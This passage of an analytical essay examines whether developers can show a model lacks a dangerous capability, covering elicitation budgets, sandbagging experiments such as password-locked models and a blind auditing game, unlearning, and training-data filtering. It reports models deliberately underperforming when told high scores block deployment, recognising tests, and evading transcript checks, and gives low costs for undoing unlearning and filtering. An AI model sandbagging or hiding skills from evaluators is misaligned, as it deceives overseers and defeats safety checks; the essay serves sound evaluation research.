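METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for a score meant to reward honest work, but it is the least cautious of the three rules for claiming that a model can't do something. When a model takes a shortcut, testers don't learn whether it could have done the task properly. Treating those attempts as missing data avoids counting them as evidence of inability, but it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

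METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So METR concluded that the model lacked these abilities mainly by comparing it with other models, after its own test was inconclusive.

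Better elicitation might have helped, because METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What published studies leave out

Outsiders who rely on published research often can't tell how hard the testers tried, or sometimes even when they ran the test. *Frontier Lag* audits this problem in academic work. Its September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of them, the researchers could compare the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

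*Frontier Lag* puts the median paper's models 10.45 points behind the best available, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with full text gave the date of the test, so the researchers estimated most of the dates. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, so the size of the lag is much less certain than its existence.

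Missing details about elicitation are harder to excuse. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2 per cent of full papers on them stated whether the testers had switched this ability on. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A policymaker could easily read such an abstract as evidence that current models can't do something, even if the researchers tested an older model with its reasoning switched off. *Frontier Lag* doesn't show that these studies reached the wrong conclusions, since nobody reran them with better models or methods.

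News reports can leave out the same details. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard setup, in which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the difference between the models on the same setup was about 55 points rather than 92.

### Replies to the upper-bound objection

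Developers have several replies, the most important being that testers have better access to the model than attackers do. This advantage is large against amateurs but mostly disappears once attackers have the weights. Barnett and Thiergart add that states are difficult to account for because their capabilities are mostly classified, so testers don't know what they need to match.

Skilled attackers may have little reason to work hard on a model that is no better than their own experts. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for current systems, but not for models that offer new abilities or make an attack cheap enough to automate.

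A second reply is that gains from elicitation may level off. Testers can check this by running the same tasks at increasing levels of effort and plotting the scores on what AISI calls a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the highest level of effort, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has flattened, more computing of the same kind probably won't help. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops making harder tasks solvable.

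Scores don't always keep rising with more computing. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. It might therefore be easier to support a claim that a model can't do a task when the task gives it little feedback, but one medical benchmark isn't enough to establish that for biological weapons.

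Astra's results show how a flat curve can mislead. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the other setup, the model scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest effort setting. A tester with only the standard results would have seen the gains shrink from 16 points to about 5 and then 3, and might have concluded that the model's limit was somewhere in the sixties. Such flattening is typical as reasoning time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A plateau shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping while everything else stays the same. Testers can also vary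 the software, prompts and training, but only in ways they have thought of.

A success rate that is still rising with more tokens doesn't necessarily refute a claim of inability, because attackers may not be able to afford the extra tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach a danger level of 60 per cent after another 5.6 doublings, at about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Going by AISI's highest cost, just under $60 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, each attempt would cost less than $3,000. The novices in the safeguards case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues have up to ten times that amount.

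If the same model gained only one point per doubling, it would need 30 more doublings, or about a billion times as many tokens, which no attacker could afford at current prices. A claim that a model can't do something can therefore be sound even if the curve never flattens completely, as long as the gains are small enough. However, the calculation assumes that a trend continues well beyond the tested range, and a new scaffold could make the curve steeper at any point.

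Developers can also leave a safety margin for a gap of known size. If a tester measures a horizon of two hours with a small budget and knows that a larger budget multiplies the horizon by seven, the adjusted figure is 14 hours. That may be acceptable if the danger begins at 100 hours, but not if it begins at ten. If it begins at 15, a small error in the multiplier could change the conclusion. The margin also covers only gaps that someone has measured, and unmeasured gaps can be large. Project Naptime, for example, raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fourteenfold.

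Leaving a wide margin was easier when models were weaker. In 2024, METR thought an autonomous model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. METR has since changed how it calculates horizons, but its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than eleven hours. Developers of leading models now have to argue about where the danger begins, which developers of earlier models could mostly avoid.

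The last reply is that testers can date their results and repeat the tests as methods improve. A claim that a model can't do something then becomes a claim about what people can elicit from it with the methods of, say, autumn 2026. This works only while the company can still withdraw the model. Each retest also has to use the new methods, since repeating the old test with the old budget would probably give much the same score.

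A low token budget can also distort a developer's plans for future models. AISI found that leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks grew about 60 per cent faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A company that scheduled its tests using the lower-budget trend could discover a dangerous capability months late.

### Standards for adequate elicitation

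Testers can't try everything, so they need a rule for when to stop. METR proposes asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test. By that standard, the original ARC-AGI-3 setup would have been inadequate for measuring what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because OpenAI tripled the score by changing two settings.

METR recommends that testers improve their prompts, software and training on one set of tasks and then measure the model on another, so that they don't just tune it to the test. They should read the records of failed attempts to check whether the model or the testing software was at fault. The computing budget should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. For a two-hour task at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is $400. AISI's longest hacking runs cost less than $60, and its usual limit allowed a twentieth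 as many tokens as those runs.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement in its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the code to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and they must match both what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The appendix mentions computing time, scaffolding, tools, further training and prompts as things testers can adjust.

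The code allows companies to use less advanced methods if those methods can conclusively rule out the risk. This is reasonable for a model that is obviously too weak to be dangerous. But a company could hardly use the exception for a model near a threshold, because less thorough tests are less able to rule out the risk. Even the state of the art includes only known methods, so a company could comply fully and still miss what an attacker discovers the following month.

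CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and companies can choose other ways to comply. The Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' public reports with the requirement and found some account of elicitation for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 listed several elicitation techniques but did not specify which tests had used each one.

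The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The companies may have done the work without reporting it. But at least three of the five models have weights that anyone can download, so nobody could withdraw them if the tests proved inadequate.

Many researchers doubt that even careful testing is enough for now. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities based on a conference with more than 100 participants, concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It calls for better elicitation and more efficient ways to infer abilities that testers struggle to bring out.

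Under METR's rule for uncertain results, if a safety argument requires 95 per cent confidence that a model is below a threshold, the whole 95 per cent interval has to be below it. When the interval includes the threshold, the developer can run the tasks again until the interval is narrow enough, provided it corrects for the chance of getting the desired result by luck when testing continues until that result appears. Otherwise it should treat the model as above the threshold. More runs reduce random error, but they can't settle whether a cheating attempt should count or whether another scaffold would raise the score. If the answer to either question could move the result across the threshold, the developer would need safeguards even though its tests never showed that the model was dangerous.

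## Models that hold back during testing

Better software or a larger token budget can help a model that lacks tools or computing time, but may do nothing for one that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A sandbagging model's scores could stay flat at every budget, and testers could mistake that for the limit of what it can do.

A model may withhold a skill because someone trained it to or as a strategy of its own, a distinction drawn in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). A company might train a model to do this to deceive auditors, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares with Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. Training could also cause it by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*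 (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that training a model not to refuse may remove only the open refusals and leave hidden underperformance. The resulting helpful-only model would then score below its ability without refusing anything.

There is some evidence that models can themselves choose to underperform on tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to hide the skill, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary testing.

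### Experiments with a known hidden skill

Testers can't tell how often they miss hidden skills in ordinary models, because they don't know which skills those models have. Researchers therefore take a model with a known skill, make it withhold that skill, and see whether testers can recover it.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging in AI models and showed that instructions alone could produce it. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, they told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under other instructions.

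Testers can sometimes detect crude underperformance of this kind from the score alone. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25 per cent right, so a model that scores well below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5 per cent on a science test when Niyigaba and colleagues told it to underperform. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models given such instructions tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that imitates a weaker one wouldn't score below chance either.

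Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hold back unless the prompt contains a password. Without it, these password-locked models imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by training the models further on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example often recovered most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

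Recovery was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level the password unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer that could be rewarded.

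*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose skills were harder to recover. These models combined password-locking with circuit breaking, a form of training that pushes a model's internal state away from its original values. Taylor and colleagues report that further training still recovered the skill, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting also failed on programming tasks.

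### A blind audit of five models

Real auditors wouldn't know which models were holding back. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, simulated this with a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. It trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model on some or all of the tests. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits that might attract suspicion.

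The blue team had to work out which models were withholding skills, and on which tests. It could compare each one with a small model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers.

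| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's confidence that it was withholding, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Withheld skills on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| **Oak** | Withheld skills only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| **Maple** | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| **Baobab** | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
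| **Yew** | Harmless copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

After the first phase, the blue team was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". New prompts had improved Cedar less than they improved some harmless models, which made it look more innocent. Its errors were also the sort made by a weaker model that wasn't holding back. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them. Yew looked suspicious because the team expected better performance from a model of its apparent size.

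In the second phase, training revealed that Cedar was holding back. Training it on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The researchers later found that the same method would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. The team had trained Oak on other subjects, seen no improvement in hacking, and concluded that the model was probably harmless.

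The method also caused false alarms. It raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, which kept the blue team suspicious of a harmless model. False alarms matter less to a developer who wants to support an inability claim, because that developer needs the highest score the model can reach, whether the model withheld the extra points or earlier tests missed them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, since detecting it is harder.

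One game with one blue team can't give a reliable detection rate. The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, where it caught one of two withholding models, somewhat suspected the other and raised no false alarms. The scoring rules may also have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to withhold, so they didn't have to reason about what to hide. A model that worked out the strategy for itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, or might resist the training that exposed Cedar.

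### Recovering skills from inside the model

Testers who have the weights can also change a model's internal activity while it answers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) compared the internal states of small models when they answered science questions honestly and when they withheld the answers. The states differed along one main direction. Resetting the internal state to its honest position along that direction, at a single layer, recovered the skill in 28 of 33 runs. The median run regained 96 per cent of the lost accuracy.

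The first method failed on the circuit-broken models. A second method, which replays the internal record that the password leaves behind, worked on them. But the first method requires examples of honest answers from the same model, and the second requires a password, although the exact wording mattered surprisingly little. An auditor might have neither for an unfamiliar model.

Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. When the researchers told models to underperform, heads that normally worked together became less closely connected. Adjusting the heads that had lost the most connections raised one model's score on a general knowledge test from 24 to 71 per cent, compared with 68 per cent after ordinary further training.

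The advantage was less consistent in models trained to hold back. The researchers tried their method on four versions of a Mistral model, two that were password-locked and two that were both password-locked and circuit-broken. The "instruct" versions, unlike the "base" versions, had been trained to follow instructions.

| Recovery method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
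|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting (better of two methods)** | 57.8% | 51.4% | 60.8% | 28.1% |
| **Ordinary further training (better of two methods)** | 39.2% | 21.5% | 58.4% | 34.0% |
| **Adjusting selected heads** | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Plain prompting did about as well as the new method on the password-locked models, and ordinary training did badly. This seems to contradict the 2024 results, possibly because Niyigaba and colleagues trained on few examples and used multiple-choice tests, the one kind of task for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples. How firmly researchers lock a model also affects how easily others can unlock it. No method was best on all four models, so testers would do better to try several and report the highest score.

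Finke and colleagues built a harder case, a model that looks for security flaws in code but doesn't report those that a weaker overseer would probably miss. The original model found 71 per cent of these flaws. The altered one reported none, even after ten rounds of prompting by another model. Three kinds of light training raised the share it reported to between 3 and 8 per cent.

More training got the model to report flaws it had been withholding. After a longer run on unrelated conversations, it reported 40 per cent of the harder flaws, and training on the flaw-finding task itself worked much faster. A tester who stopped after light training would have wrongly concluded that the model had almost no skill at finding flaws. The researchers had prepared the model to resist most of the testers' methods, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. The model also identified the flaws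 while reasoning privately. The testers in the experiment couldn't read that reasoning, but a developer testing its own model usually could.

### Checks on released models

Anthropic looks for sandbagging in the transcripts of its own dangerous-capability tests. According to *Sandbagging*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, it used 1,000 transcripts for that model, 597 of them from a helpful-only version working on biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. Anthropic had also sampled 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6, including some from partly trained versions.

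This check might catch a model that writes down its plan or makes absurd mistakes, but similar analysis found nothing suspicious about Cedar. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the check relies on a model mentioning in its visible reasoning that it is hiding something. On its reading, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Taylor and colleagues partly agree. They think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without specific training, but they give no strong assurance of this.

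When a check finds no sign that a model is holding back, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the check would catch a model that was. Suppose testers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is holding back, and their checks never raise false alarms. If reading transcripts would expose one such model in five, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4 per cent. If training the model on correct answers would expose nine in ten, finding nothing lowers it to about 0.5 per cent.

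Visible reasoning may also become less informative. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra relies on it less than earlier models did. Astra also mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of the model less useful. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Those tests measure behaviour rather than capability, but a model that recognises one kind of test may recognise the other.

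### Whether a withheld skill reaches users

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the fear that a model will "play dumb" in an audit and show a dangerous skill after release. Whether an adversarial user would benefit depends on why the model withholds the skill.

The worst case for misuse is a model that withholds the skill only when it recognises a test. Users would then get the skill without having to look for it. The developer might also have released the model with weaker safeguards in that area after concluding that it lacked the skill.

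If a password unlocks a skill, the skill is available to whoever trained the model and to anyone else who discovers the password. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, because people could then misuse it through a company's ordinary service. Users might also unlock a skill by accident. Whether Oak held back depended on an incidental detail of how the hacking exercises presented their tools, so a customer with slightly different software could have got better results than the blue team without knowing why.

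A model might instead withhold the skill from everyone. An attacker who can only send it prompts may then fail to elicit the skill, just as the testers did. If the weights can be downloaded, an attacker can train the model and may recover the skill.

In any of these cases, an inability claim can fail as suddenly as a safeguard does when someone finds a universal jailbreak. The model built by Finke and colleagues reported none of the harder flaws when prompted, although the original had found 71 per cent of them. A safety margin of 20 or even 40 points wouldn't cover that difference. This weakens the usual argument for preferring inability claims, which is that better elicitation after release should raise a well-tested model's score only modestly.

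Further training on good examples can restore much of the confidence in an inability claim. But training on other subjects did nothing to reveal Oak's hacking skill, so developers need to train on the proxy task itself, though not on the dangerous one. If the proxy is valid and training has brought out everything the model can do on it, continued failure on the proxy supports the inability claim even if the model would have held back on the dangerous task.

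Training can also teach a model something new. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points after training but by only 13 when it was given its password, so the trained score overstated the ability Oak had been withholding. Overstating ability is the safer error when a developer claims that a model can't do something, although it could lead the developer to add safeguards the model doesn't need.

The harder problem is finding correct answers to train on when a task is open-ended or beyond human experts. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model could make this training fail by consistently underperforming, which Taylor and colleagues call exploration hacking. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, so those tests would have been less likely to expose a model that did this. If nobody can supply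 a correct answer and the model never gives one, testers have little way to tell whether it is withholding the skill or lacks it.

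## Absent, suppressed and user-supplied capabilities

When a model fails a dangerous task, the capability may be absent because the model never acquired it, or suppressed because later training prevents the model from using it. The model may also have most of what the task requires but lack one part that a user could supply. The weaker model in the opening example got several steps of its plan wrong. Those mistakes would defeat a beginner, but a trained chemist might correct them.

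An inability claim is true if the model lacks the capability, at least until someone teaches it to the model. If the capability is only suppressed, the claim is false, because an inability claim has to hold with every safeguard removed. If the model lacks only part of the capability, whether the claim is true depends on the user, who may be able to supply the missing part.

Refusal is a kind of suppression, so a jailbreak can get past it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety training adds a behavioural "wrapper" to a model's capabilities without removing them.

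Even specialists in safety cases can overlook this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 112 studies to classify the claims a safety case can make. One category covers claims that a system is safe because of limits on what it can do. These limits may be external, such as having no internet connection, or "intrinsic", meaning they come from the model itself. A refusal counts as external if a filter produces it and as intrinsic if the model learned it in training.

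This is a reasonable way to record where a limit comes from, since a customer who runs the model without the company's filters will still encounter the trained refusals. But the intrinsic group also includes real inability, and Lee and colleagues' example of an intrinsic argument conflates refusal with inability. It combines the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" with the claim that safety training makes it refuse in the scenarios tested. Those refusals can't support a claim about modified models, because modifying a model can remove its refusals.

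Lee and colleagues allow their categories to overlap, so a developer could classify refusal as inability and run the wrong test. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating trained refusals as evidence of trustworthiness.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. If it worked, a developer could make an inability claim about a model that used to have the capability.

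*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports tests of eight unlearning methods on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers used each method to remove knowledge related to hazardous biology, then tried to recover it. Some attacks used only user text input, while others tampered with the model's weights or internal activity. The researchers measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25 per cent. The table gives the results for the original model and four of the methods.

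| | After unlearning | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 70% (no unlearning) | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| **RMU** | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| **ELM** | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| **Representation rerouting** | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| **TAR** | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Brief retraining brought back knowledge of the subject that someone who could only send text to these models might well have thought was gone. With at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, the researchers recovered over 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. TAR mostly resisted retraining, but it had also ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

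Such a small amount of training could hardly have taught the model a branch of biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which ten examples restored most of an unlearned model's hazardous capabilities. The examples were unrelated to the hazardous subject, so they could not have taught it to the model. The researchers who found this concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mainly hides knowledge.

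Newer unlearning methods may withstand retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents one designed to do so, but warns that developers could rely too much on unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

The tampering experiments also suggest that retraining is a useful test for models that stay on a company's own computers. If retraining a model on a subject recovers nothing, a customer's prompts probably won't recover anything either. Retraining recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of 65 versions of the unlearned models, and on 60 when compared with attacks that AISI had kept secret from most of the team. All 65 versions came from the same small model, though, so other models may behave differently.

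### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also filter the training data to try to stop the model from acquiring the capability. Filtering isn't a safeguard in the sense used so far, because there is no existing capability to restrict, but researchers often call it one.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens, but their data differed. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A looser version used a classifier in the final phase to restore harmless documents. Filtering took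 less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that hid the answer options, and showed no loss of general ability on standard tests. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the missing biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which had suppressed the knowledge in a model that already had it. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

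Attackers can still teach a model what filtering kept out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues retrained filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best methods applied after training. But anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that the resistance isn't large in absolute terms.

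In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50, and that reversing the filtering costs less than $100. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant at that stage. Even a run several times as long would cost only a few hundred dollars.

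Suitable data may be much harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for the real material. The novices in the safeguards case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues couldn't afford that. But only one person has to assemble the data, because anyone who retrains a downloadable model with it can share the result.

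Filtering training data gives little protection when users can obtain the data that was removed. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised models that learn from protein sequences. The models performed worse on viral proteins, with bigger losses in larger models, but about as well as before on other proteins. Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case.

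Two other teams have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to acquire, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

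A model like this still knows some medicine, about as much as a far smaller training run would have taught it. Filters also miss some knowledge. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through otherwise English documents. Absence is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer has to show that what remains is too little to be dangerous.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted the tokens of medical text it took to retrain each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

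| Method | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (1.03 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| **Filtering alone** | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| **Filtering, then unlearning with RMU** | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| **Filtering with suppression during training** | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, the combination required 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone. The combination had almost no effect on general text but made the model worse at biology. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in the model's original training. It is also unclear whether such a model lacks the knowledge or suppresses it. If attackers can download the weights, the amount of retraining needed matters more than which is true, and a claim that the model cannot do something should state how much retraining it allows for.

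Filtering may also work better for some dangers than for others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking would probably be difficult to filter out, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

### Knowledge and skills that users supply

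A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summary, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

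How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can find a document by searching can also read it without a model, so the uplift may be small. Their test shows that filtered models can use information they never learned. It doesn't show that the models help people who already have that information, because the team designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary.

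If a user gives the model a document that supplies only one of several things the user lacks, the model could still provide a lot of uplift by supplying the others. Suppose a task requires success at four independent skills. The model succeeds 90 per cent of the time at three of them and 2 per cent of the time at the fourth, perhaps because the developer filtered that subject out of its training data. Working alone, it completes the task about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02), far below a danger level of 60 per cent. People who use the model can rely on it for the skills it performs better than they do and on themselves for the rest.

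| User | Success without the model | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginner, 5% at every skill** | Under 0.001% | 3.6% |
| **The same beginner with a manual that raises the fourth skill to 50%** | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| **Specialist, 90% at the fourth skill and 30% at the others** | 2.4% | 66% |
| **Expert, 90% at every skill** | 66% | 66% |

Neither the manual nor the model helps the beginner much alone, but together they give a better than one in three chance of success. The specialist gains the most and passes the danger level, while the expert gains nothing. The model is the same in every row, and testing it alone would have left an apparent safety margin of more than 58 points. Testing each skill separately, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, would have shown that the model lacked one skill.

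Real skills are harder to separate than those in the example, which also assumes that people know what the model is bad at. A beginner might trust its answer on the fourth skill and fail. Still, an ordinary test of a model alone can't rule out that a user like the specialist will supply the missing skill, so testers have begun to include the user in their tests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) includes a test that simulates a person who already knows part of a hazardous field and wants to learn more.

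In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed them. The study recommends recruiting participants who resemble the attackers of concern in technical background, education and familiarity with the field, and setting realistic limits on their resources. Nobody carried out the plans, so the results cover only planning.

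Users can bring in other models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can combine individually safe models to cause harm that none would enable alone.

### What an inability claim has to specify

The claim "this model can't do the task" is too vague to test. The developer has to specify which model it means, including whether the model's refusals are still in place and how much retraining the claim allows for. The developer also has to list the tools and documents the model can use, since a model trained on filtered data may be able to find the missing information with a search engine. The claim also has to specify the users' skills, money and time.

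The claim also needs a date, because the other conditions change. Someone may publish a dataset that makes retraining easy, or release another model that is good at the missing skill. In the example, either event could make the model dangerous in a beginner's hands, even though its developer had changed nothing.

A testable version of the claim might be that, as of October 2026, a person with no laboratory experience has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the task using web search and the model with its refusals removed and up to $1,000 of retraining. This is much narrower than saying that the model is harmless whoever uses it, and the developer would need a separate argument for specialists.

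If that argument is that specialists won't get access because the company checks its customers, the developer is relying on a safeguard. The same is true if the claim holds only without certain documents and the company keeps those documents from the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest such an arrangement, in which a company hosts a filtered model and lets only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. The model alone might really lack the capability, but an adversarial user would then attack the company's checks on who can use the database.

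## Releasing models that are above a capability threshold

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues predicted that inability arguments would lose their central place in safety cases. Researchers had fairly well-established methods for making inability arguments, but the arguments that would have to replace them had neither established methods nor a real-world track record. Mistakes would also have worse consequences by the time developers depended on these newer arguments.

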